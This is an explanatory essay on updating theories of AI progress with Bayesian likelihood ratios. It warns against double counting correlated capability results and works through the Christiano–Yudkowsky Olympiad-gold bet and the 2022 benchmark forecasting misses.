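# Updating theories of AI progress on surprising capability results

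## Theories of AI progress and what counts as evidence against them

Forecasters estimate what AI systems will be able to do, and by when, using surveys of researchers, prediction markets, measured trends and models of the resources that go into AI research. The forecast dates have moved a good deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, reports that the median survey date for "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that outperform people at every task, moved from 2060 to 2047 between one year's survey and the next.

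A theory of AI progress is a set of claims about how AI capabilities develop, definite enough to make some results more probable than others. A capability result is a public demonstration or measurement of what an AI system can do. Many revisions to these theories follow surprising results. When a result surprises someone who holds a theory, they have to decide whether it counts against the theory, and by how much. Probability theory gives a fairly simple answer for a single result. But surprises tend to come in runs, from the same models and training methods, and a forecaster who treats them as independent evidence can become far too confident.

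### Trends, causes and limits

The simplest theories extend a measured trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sarma and colleagues estimate that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Extending that trend gives a date for any task length without requiring an explanation of why the horizon grows, but the date depends on the period used to fit the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, on METR's original set of tasks, the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and about every 165 days from 2023 onward. Over two years the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 13 and the faster one by 21, so a seventeenfold gain would exceed the slower trend but fall short of the faster one. A trend is therefore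 a testable theory only if its proponents specify the period it is based on and how much scatter they expect around it.

Causal models start from the inputs to research. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), a model's time horizon depends on compute (computing power) and algorithms, and improving algorithms takes experiments that also need compute. If so, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, which a trend line alone would not predict. Other models add feedback. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. In the usual equation for this loop, software quality A grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is effective research labour, λ measures the return to adding labour and β measures how fast ideas get harder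 to find. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, so growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is less than β. The modeller must still specify how inputs translate into capabilities. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows for exponential growth in effective compute, which counts algorithmic gains as extra computing power, to produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between.

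Other theories set a limit on what a method can do. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, holds that language models of the current type cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, sensory grounding and the capacity to plan. Gary Marcus doubts how far deep learning in general can go. One clear success at something the limit rules out would refute such a claim, so the risk of refutation depends on where the theorist sets the limit. "Cannot reach human-level intelligence" rules out no particular test score. To test it, a critic has to add an auxiliary assumption, for instance that a certain kind of puzzle requires planning. If a model then solves the puzzle, the theorist can drop the assumption and keep the theory. OpenAI's o3 model raised this issue for François Chollet's theory of intelligence.

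### Why a surprise needs a rival

An English court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infants after a medical expert put the frequency of two cot deaths in a family like hers at 1 in 73 million. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) pointed out that the rarity of an event on its own has little value as evidence. Two murders in one family may be even rarer, so the jury needed to compare how probable the deaths were under each explanation.

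The same holds for AI. Suppose a result had a probability of 0.05 on a forecaster's theory. She has every reason to be surprised. But if the only rival theory on offer gave the result 0.01, her surprise is evidence for her own theory, by a factor of five. Bayes' rule in its odds form makes the comparison explicit. For a gradual theory, a fast theory and a result E:

P(fast | E) / P(gradual | E) = [P(E | fast) / P(E | gradual)] × [P(fast) / P(gradual)]

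The last bracket is the odds before the result, and the left-hand side is the odds after it. P(E | fast) is the fast theory's *likelihood* for the result, the probability it gave to E before anyone had seen the result. The fraction in the middle is the *likelihood ratio*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that evidence influences the comparison only through this ratio. A ratio of two is one *bit* of evidence, and a ratio of eight is three bits. Multiplying ratios adds their bits, which is why Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends the logarithmic form for getting a feel for the strength of evidence.

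Even an astonishing result leaves the odds between two theories unchanged if it was equally likely under both, which is a likelihood ratio of one. Sarma and colleagues describe a group they call economic sceptics, who expect AI to transform the economy slowly because firms, regulators and supply chains adjust slowly. Many of them could see a model pass a very hard test a decade early without their view being weakened, since they disagree with the optimists about what happens after the capability exists.

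A current dispute over METR's time-horizon trend shows how small a likelihood ratio can be. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of compute spending. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the model capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If the tenfold pace lasts to the end of 2026, a forecaster who merely extended the recent trend will have done better than the essay's causal account. But if that account split its predicted slowdown evenly between the two years, it gave a probability of about a half to no slowdown in 2026,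 so the trend theory gains at most one bit of evidence.

The rival theory also has to be specific. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay on the use of Bayesian language in AI debates, argues that a forecaster needs at least one, and ideally two, concrete hypotheses that explain most of the evidence, and must understand each well enough to reason as if it were true. A rival such as "something else is going on" is too vague to give the evidence a usable likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a probability calculated by comparing two theories assumes that one of them is correct, and that a third theory nobody has yet formulated might fit the evidence better than either.

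### Two results, one after the other

With more than one result the arithmetic changes. For results X and Y and any theory T, the chain rule gives

P(X, Y | T) = P(X | T) × P(Y | X, T)

The final term is the *conditional likelihood* of Y, its probability on the theory once X has happened. With more results, the probability of each is conditional on all the earlier ones. A forecaster may drop those conditions only if the results are independent given the theory. Successes will be correlated overall because a fast world produces many early ones. But each likelihood already assumes one theory or the other, so only correlation that remains under that assumption is a problem.

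Suppose a gradual theory and a fast theory of AI progress are equally likely. X might be a high score on hard mathematics problems, and Y a high score on hard programming problems a few months later. X has a probability of 0.1 under the gradual theory and 0.4 under the fast one. Y has the same probabilities if we don't know whether X happened. After X, however, Y would no longer surprise anyone much.

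| | Gradual theory | Fast theory | Ratio, fast to gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Y, once X has happened | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.125 |
| X and Y together | 0.08 | 0.36 | 4.5 |

The joint ratio of 4.5 takes the fast theory from 50% to 82%. Nearly all of that update comes from X, and Y adds about a sixth of a bit. Someone who used the standalone numbers for Y would multiply 4 by 4 to get 16, which would put the fast theory at 94% and the gradual theory at 6% instead of 18%.

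This is *double counting*, which means treating a result as fresh evidence when earlier results had already made it probable. The expert in the Clark case double counted by squaring the estimated probability of a single cot death, although, as the Royal Statistical Society wrote, unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely. The essay on Bayesian updating gives the example of someone who was surprised by GPT-4 because they had not expected human feedback to control a large language model's behaviour so well. That person should not be surprised all over again when cheap fine-tuning also works, or when researchers steer a model by altering its internal activations. Most of the evidence against their old theory came from GPT-4, even though each new paper on steering feels like further evidence.

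A figure like 0.8 could come from uncertainty about a new training method. Suppose the gradual theorist gives the method a one in eight chance of working. If it works, X and Y each have a probability of 0.8; if it fails, neither happens. Before either result is known, X and Y each have a probability of 1/8 × 0.8 = 0.1. When X happens, the theorist learns that the method works, and the probability of Y rises to 0.8. The fast theorist gets 0.4 before X and 0.9 after it in the same way, by giving the method a four in nine chance of working. The two theorists disagreed about whether the method would work, and X settled that. In a reply to the essay, a reader makes the general point that most theories leave some quantities open, so a likelihood is an average over those unknowns and can be very sensitive to how the theorist weighted them at the start.

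If the gradual theorist instead explains X as a trick that works only in mathematics, they are in effect betting heavily against Y, so P(Y | X, gradual) stays at 0.1 while the other numbers stay the same. Given X, Y then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9, which is more than three bits. The joint ratio becomes 36, and the probability of the fast theory rises to 97%. Multiplying the standalone ratios to get 16 would have understated the evidence. Dependence between results can therefore strengthen the later evidence as well as weaken it. Y adds little if both theories expect it to follow X, but it may be a better test than X if only one of them does.

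The same arithmetic applies to failures. If Y had failed to arrive in the first version, the gradual theory would have gained a factor of two (0.2 against 0.1). In the second version it would have gained a factor of nine, more than enough to cancel the evidence from X. Sceptics who make the narrower claim therefore lose more support if Y arrives and gain more if it doesn't.

Intuition is a poor guide to weighing dependent evidence. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, asked 200 people to compare reports from two experts on whether sabotage had caused a plane crash. Each expert, working alone, was wrong 20% of the time. In one scenario, the first expert had seen the second's report before writing her own. In the paper's illustrative figures, her report alone raises the probability of sabotage to 84%, compared with 80% if she had worked independently, because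 seeing her colleague's findings makes her more accurate on balance. When both experts report sabotage, the probability is 94% if they worked independently and 90% if the first had seen the second's report. When participants had only the first report, they chose the answer implied by their own stated probabilities 34% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the three options.

### Where the dependence comes from

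One source of dependence between results is that they come from the same system. A single new model can set records on many tests at once because an underlying ability that nobody observes directly raises its scores together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one estimate of a model's general strength. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge research experiments against human experts, plots its results against that index and finds a close fit, with an R² of 0.95. Anyone who knew a model's index score could therefore have guessed most of its TasteVal result. However, the fit uses one line for models before GPT-5.2 and another for those after, so a forecaster with only the earlier line would have missed the break.

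A second score from the same system still has some value, at least as a check that the first was not a fluke. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) give an example in which two friends predict a storm. Their agreement raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 82% if they relied on separate weather reports, and still raises it to 76% if they relied on the same one.

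Results from different systems, even from different companies, are linked when they rest on the same idea. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) attributes the gains in both coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the answers in both fields. Success in one should therefore have raised everyone's probability of success in the other. Designing new evaluations of AI systems is hard to check automatically, and when METR asked models to do it, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Someone who believes that reinforcement learning helps only where answers are checkable would still give success at such work a low probability, even after many more mathematics records. This is the situation in which Y carried a ratio of nine, so a string of useful designs next year would be far stronger evidence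 against this view than another coding record.

Finally, AI can help to build later AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the speed-up. In a case like this, X is evidence about Y and also helps to cause it. Theories of feedback disagree about how strong that effect is. A model that codes well should bring the next model forward by a lot if research is short of skilled labour, but hardly at all if compute is the bottleneck. The forecaster cannot just correct for the dependence between X and Y, because the delay between them is evidence about how strong it is.

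A correlation between results is not enough to identify its source. Pilditch and colleagues make this point about human witnesses, whose reports may agree because they saw the same evidence, conferred, or had the same training. These causes have different consequences once circumstances change. For AI results, there are some rough clues to the source. A shared system produces a cluster of records from one model, while a shared idea spreads to other developers. Feedback should appear after a delay and be strongest where AI does most of the research.

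Forecasts depend on one another as well. Sarma and colleagues call surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models "independent" methods, and argue that their common shift towards earlier dates strengthens the signal. But they also note that surveys can capture researchers' reactions to events such as the release of GPT-3, that markets often move quickly after major model releases, and that modellers revised their dates when algorithms improved faster than expected. Much of the same news therefore influenced all three methods, and their agreement is better evidence that different groups interpreted it similarly than that they had separate evidence for earlier dates.

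### When nobody states the conditional likelihoods

Forecasters seldom publish the probability they would give to Y if X happened, which is the number that matters most here. A reader can still do a fair amount without it.

If a result has conditional probability p under one theory, it can favour a rival theory by a factor of at most 1/p, because no probability exceeds one. For example, if a gradual theorist would have given Y a probability of 0.8 after seeing X, a rival who predicted Y with certainty gains only a factor of 1.25. A successful advance prediction is therefore weaker evidence for a theory over its rivals if their proponents had also come to expect the result before it occurred.

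A reader who is unsure of a probability can also use a range. Suppose they keep the fast theory's 0.9 for Y but can only place the gradual theory's figure between 0.5 and 0.9. The ratio for Y is then between 1 and 1.8, the joint ratio is between 4 and 7.2, and the fast theory's probability is between 80% and 88%. The reader can therefore rule out 94% without settling on an exact figure for Y.

A cruder method is to group results that share a model or a training method and count each group once. This prevents the worst double counting, but it also discards evidence when a method succeeds where one of the theories predicted it would fail, so those successes should be counted separately. The essay on Bayesian updating suggests a check on the total. If the likelihood ratios multiply to an enormous number but no single result seemed like a revelation at the time, the numbers are probably wrong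 or the forecaster has counted one impression several times.

The best substitute for a stated conditional likelihood is a dated forecast. Anyone who publishes a probability for one result after an earlier result is known has given a conditional likelihood, and a second forecaster who answers the same question at the same time gives the rival theory's. A bet at known odds, or a series of forecasts on one question, is more useful here than a single date for human-level AI, because a reader can see what each forecaster already knew and what each still thought improbable.

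## The 2022 bet on an AI winning Mathematical Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which some of the world's best secondary-school mathematicians write proofs for six problems over two days. In February 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published his own and Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasts of whether an AI would win gold by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%, while Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put it above 16%. In July 2025 two AI systems scored exactly the points needed for gold, so Yudkowsky won the bet.

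Both sides of the bet gave a probability for the same event, which is rare in disputes about AI progress. Christiano also wrote down in advance how he would change his mind, so readers can check both the size and direction of his revisions.

### Smooth or abrupt progress

The two men disagree about *takeoff*, the passage from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* places Christiano among the gradualists, who expect continuous progress, and Yudkowsky among those who expect an abrupt transition near human level. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, who thought the AI revolution would be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution.

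Christiano reasons from how other technologies developed. The first version of an invention is usually bad, and few people work on it. By the time it matters to the economy, many firms are competing to improve it and the gains come in small steps. He expects AI progress to follow this pattern and then speed up over a few years as AI systems take over AI research. Yudkowsky prefers the example of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines hadn't. He doubts that anyone studying trends in the travel industry could have predicted the date of its first flight.

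They had already argued about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* reproduces Yudkowsky's argument that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go performance. If so, a small addition might also produce a large jump in general intelligence.

Christiano compared AlphaGo with the earlier trend, in which Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. A stone is a unit of handicap worth roughly one amateur grade. The first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the programs of four years earlier, which is close to what the trend predicted. Its successor gained about eight stones more, helped by much more computing power. Christiano first estimated that it was about six years ahead of the trend, then revised this to about ten, which he agreed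 was a lot. But few people had worked on Go before DeepMind did, and his theory allows for large jumps in neglected fields. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones in hindsight because they made the jump look small. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

Yudkowsky said Christiano's theory should have made AlphaGo surprising, and Christiano said it didn't. They couldn't settle this because neither had published a probability for AlphaGo beforehand. They looked for a bet instead, but struggled to find one because each believed his theory fitted the ordinary record of AI, and both would have checked the same trends before making a forecast. Yudkowsky listed some events he thought more likely on Christiano's theory than on his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years and a $10 trillion training run, but neither looked likely to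 settle anything soon. The Olympiad was the only clear disagreement that would be resolved soon.

### One bit against an eighth of a bit

Yudkowsky doubled the 8% then shown on Metaculus, a forecasting site, to get 16%. Christiano started at about 1% for gold in 2024, then reviewed ten years of past papers and found them easier for machines than he remembered. Solving four of the six problems was sometimes enough for gold, and in some years a program could solve several of the problems by brute force. He raised his figure to 8%, and gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem on any of the papers. Christiano set out these forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* just after OpenAI announced progress on formal mathematics problems, and he later took Yudkowsky's figure to be exactly 16%.

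A forecast's score in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero and every other score is negative. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio.

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | log₂ 0.08 = −3.64 | log₂ 0.16 = −2.64 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
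| No gold | log₂ 0.92 = −0.12 | log₂ 0.84 = −0.25 | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

The stakes were lopsided because both men thought gold unlikely. If no AI won gold, Christiano would have outscored Yudkowsky by only about an eighth of a bit. He would have needed eight such results to make up for one gold. Each man expected to gain 0.04 or 0.05 bits by his own probability, so the bet was a weak test from the start. Christiano said so, and wished they had more bets.

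The scores also show that both of them thought gold was unlikely. One reader of the post guessed 30%, based only on a feeling that the problem would be easier than people thought. That guess scores −1.74, which is 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky and 1.9 bits better than Christiano.

A simple *mixture of experts* shows how this kind of credit works. Suppose a forecaster averages Christiano's and Yudkowsky's predictions with equal weight, which gives her a 12% probability of gold. Once she knows the outcome, she multiplies each man's weight by the probability he gave to it, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Because an AI won gold, Christiano ends up with a third of the weight and Yudkowsky with two thirds. Without gold, Christiano would have had 52% and Yudkowsky 48%.

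Suppose Christiano and Yudkowsky each have 1,000 units of money and bet at the odds implied by a 12% chance of gold. If both follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's money, Christiano stakes 333 units against Yudkowsky's 45. If an AI wins gold, Christiano ends with 667 units and Yudkowsky with 1,333. If not, Christiano ends with 1,045 and Yudkowsky with 955. In both cases, their money is split in the same proportions as the weights. A reader checked Christiano's claim with nearly the same example, at slightly different odds.

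### Updates announced in advance

Christiano wrote that an AI winning gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. In odds, the first change is from 1/3 to 2/3, a likelihood ratio of two. The second is from 3/7 to 1, a ratio of 2.3. He also said that a gold would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and that his own error bars were too narrow.

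Announcing an update for one outcome commits a forecaster to an update for the other. His probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities he would hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. With 8% on gold, and x standing for his probability of transformative AI by 2040 if gold doesn't come,

0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x

so x is about 0.237. Four Olympiads without gold should therefore have lowered Christiano's 25% to just under 24%, and his 30% for a hard takeoff to about 28%. The same numbers imply that he gave gold a probability of about 13% if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% if it wasn't. Someone who plans to revise sharply after a success but not at all after a failure has made an arithmetical mistake, and publishing the plan lets other people find it.

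He was equally specific about what the bet would not test. It would be weak evidence about the nature of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. It would not test the extrapolation of trends, since Olympiad results showed almost no trend. It would also not test his claim that progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. The bet would mostly test his intuition about how hard Olympiad problems are for machines, in a field he had never worked in. That intuition was an auxiliary assumption, so losing the bet would leave most of his theory intact.

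Christiano thought an AI was much more likely to win bronze or silver than gold, with a chance of perhaps 20%, because many Olympiad problems can be solved with routine methods, after which the difficulty rises steeply. Yudkowsky had given no probability for the lower medals, so Christiano would give him no credit for such a result unless he committed to one.

### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned a silver-medal score by solving four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. DeepMind's announcement, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, said that people had first translated the problems into formal language by hand and that the systems took up to three days on some of them. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours each.

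In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market on the bet, Christiano recalled thinking that an AI might solve the easiest problems, geometry and certain types of equation, but probably not hard combinatorics (problems about counting and arrangement). He called this "a pretty good match" for the 2024 result. Traders reacted more strongly than he did, and the price jumped by 20 and then 30 percentage points around the news, to about 69%.

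By early 2025 the market price on Manifold had reached 85%. Leading language models then scored below 5% in a test on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a national contest of similar difficulty, and traders argued about whether that mattered for a bet open to any kind of AI. They also argued about the wording, because Yudkowsky had once said the capability would exist "by end of 2025", which might let a company run a new model on old problems it had already seen. Christiano ruled that only an AI built before the 2025 contest would count. He said he would have given about 10% to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 paper until the end of the year. Against Yudkowsky's 16%, that would have reduced the credit for gold from one bit to about two thirds of a bit. At one point before the contest, the price was down to 45%.

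In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. The models worked within the human time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Only Google had formally entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and the IMO certified its score. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that extra time, help with the wording or a choice among many attempts can turn a poor result into a gold one. Christiano's terms already covered much of this. They required the human time limits and a single final proof for each problem, gave no partial credit, and barred companies from adjusting a system after seeing the problems. He had also said he would accept a company's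 own grading if it looked defensible. The market went to 93% on OpenAI's announcement and later resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, with Christiano confirming the result.

Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and no AI solved it (it was the sixth). He was right about that, but it didn't count in his favor against Yudkowsky, who had never given a probability for it. It did matter for his own beliefs, because he had said in 2022 that his updates would be "somewhat more limited" if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so 40% and 50% overstate what he had committed to.

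### Dividing one bit between two medals

Yudkowsky's one bit of evidence covers the whole period from February 2022 to July 2025, including the 2024 silver. If both men thought a 2024 silver was equally likely given that gold would follow, then by the chain rule, the ratio of their probabilities for silver multiplied by the ratio for gold after silver must equal two.

| Expectation of silver | Ratio from silver | Ratio from gold, after silver | Product |
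|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's is half as high again | 1.5 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's is twice as high | 2 | 1 | 2 |

For the middle row, suppose Christiano would have given a 2024 silver 10% and a gold after that 45%, while Yudkowsky would have given them 15% and 60%. The joint probabilities are 4.5% and 9%. Someone who started with equal confidence in the two forecasters should have moved to 60% for Yudkowsky after the silver and 67% after the gold. If she moved to 60% after the silver and then applied the full factor of two between the joint probabilities when the bet resolved, she would count the silver twice and reach 75%.

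Christiano's refusal to update on silver belongs in the top row, and it is consistent if the whole update then comes from gold. The bottom row describes someone who thinks that, after the silver, both men assigned gold the same probability. For that person, the 2025 result gave no further evidence about which of them to trust.

The same mistake is easy to make with the announced updates. When the silver news broke, one commenter proposed moving partway to Christiano's 2022 conclusions, since gold now stood at 69% on the market. That is reasonable if silver matters only as a sign that gold is coming. Averaging 40% and 23.7% with weights of 69% and 31% gives about a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2040. Gold should then have raised the estimate to 40%, but doubling the odds from 35% would have raised it to 52%. By 2025 many people had also raised their estimates for other reasons, such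 as better language models, and some of that progress made gold possible, so they had even less reason to apply a factor that Christiano had worked out from what he knew in 2022.

The way AI reached gold was also evidence, though the bet didn't cover it. Scores rose from 28 one year to 35 the next, which is not much of a leap. In 2021 Christiano had suggested a side bet on whether an AI that won gold would solve all six problems. He put that at 20% and guessed that Yudkowsky, who thought AI more likely to leap past human level, might say at least 50%. They never agreed on terms. If Yudkowsky had accepted 50%, the actual result of five solved problems would have favored Christiano by 0.8 to 0.5, or about two thirds of a bit, and made up for most of what he lost on the gold.

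Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold added little to what earlier results had shown about AI's mathematical ability. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates Olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is very easy and 50 is "brutal". He gave the five problems the models solved ratings between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one a 50. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google had announced that its Deep Think model had solved one rated 30. Only one earlier Olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below. Epoch AI credits the models only with an advance in reliability, because they got five written proofs right with a single submission for each, in a field where a computer can't check the answer automatically.

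That seems hard to reconcile with a market price of 45%. But, as one trader pointed out, much of the uncertainty was about whether the organisers would choose problems that suited machines and whether the big companies would make a serious attempt. Christiano and Yudkowsky had no obvious reason to disagree about either. Learning that the exam was unusually easy should raise both men's probabilities of gold, and it probably brings the ratio between them closer to one. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* gave readers advice that was good for this bet, which was to look beyond the colour of the medal.

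### The forecaster and the theory

A reader of the 2022 post thought the factor of two was too large. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had spent much effort on the Olympiad question, so the reader would shift the odds between them by a factor of only about 1.05 after a gold and 1.005 after no gold. Another reader explained that the factor of two came from treating the two men's views as weights in a mixture of experts, or as a Kelly bettor's money, and is right for those cases. But the bet compared a few hours of Christiano's thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, and people want to know whose theory is correct. Christiano largely agreed, replying that neither of them had particularly careful views and that it would be reasonable not to update very much. He also moved his remark about doubling Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote.

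One way to quantify the objection is to ask how much of the gap between 8% and 16% came from the theories. If all of it did, the ratio is two. If half did, and the rest was guesswork that either man might have made, the theories imply roughly 10% and 14%, a ratio of 1.4. The reader's ratio of 1.05 corresponds to 11.7% and 12.3%, which would mean that only about 7% of the gap came from the theories.

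The history of the two forecasts suggests a low share. Yudkowsky got his by doubling a crowd forecast. Christiano raised his from about 1% to 8% within a short time because he had looked at some old exam papers, without any news about AI. If he had not looked at them and had kept the 4% he gave for the end of 2025, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits from the same gold medal. Christiano wrote on Manifold that this early revision was "not really about AI forecasting", and that a wish to stay consistent had probably kept his final number too low.

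But Christiano also put the loss down to fast progress. In the same comment, written before the 2025 contest, he said that public progress in mathematics over four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, and that this mattered more than his misjudgement of the problems. That is a mild surprise about the speed of AI, and someone who thinks progress is smooth but faster than Christiano supposed could explain it as well as Yudkowsky can. Several people in the 2022 discussion already held that view. One of them took Yudkowsky's side of the bet for what he thought were different reasons, and guessed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion. A gold medal therefore counted against Christiano's forecast, but it didn't favour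 Yudkowsky's theory over the view that progress is smooth but faster than Christiano supposed.

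## Forecasts of the MATH and MMLU tests that missed in 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 people forecast the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks (standard tests) on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The Olympiad bet had only two possible outcomes, but these forecasters gave a probability distribution over all possible scores, so readers can check both how far off they were and how surprised they should have been by the results.

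By the start of 2025, the best score on MATH, the test where the forecasts missed by the most, had reached 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

### Four forecasts for June 2022

MATH consists of problems from secondary-school mathematics contests. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exams from school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system recognises actions in short videos. The fourth question covered adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures accuracy on small images altered to fool the system.

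| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the MATH and MMLU results were both far above what forecasters had expected, outside their 90% ranges. The other two results were off-centre but within the range the forecasters had thought possible. On MATH, they had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the 2022 score came about three years early. Steinhardt had thought even that schedule wildly optimistic, since the record in 2021 was 6.9%.

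Google published the MATH result of its Minerva model on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasting question closed. The record until then was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were just bad at forecasting. Payouts averaged only about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution anyone could enter. The interface limit could explain the MMLU miss. If the forecast was a bell curve centred on 57.1%, a standard deviation of 6.3 points would have put the result on the edge of the 90% range. For MATH, the standard deviation would have had to be about 23 points, even though the forecast was centred on 12.7% and scores can't fall below zero. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, judged his own entries similarly. He gave a 40% chance that a better interface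 would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range, but thought the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH record for 2026, with no limit on the shape of the distribution. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 was slower than forecast, which worried Steinhardt because it suggested that safety properties were lagging behind capabilities. If AI as a whole were moving much faster than forecasters thought, results should have beaten the forecasts on all four tests. They beat them by a wide margin on the two language tests and a small one on video, but fell slightly short on robustness. This better fits the narrower claim that language models were improving faster than expected, though the robustness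 shortfall of 3.8 points is weak evidence.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a larger exercise from June to October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record on short-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

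| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio, experts to superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, or six bits of evidence for the experts over the superforecasters. That would raise a 50% probability to 98%.

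Other results from the tournament give reason to doubt such confidence. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts in both fields tended to predict faster progress, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks of the coming century, so the misses are little help in deciding whose long-range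 views to trust.

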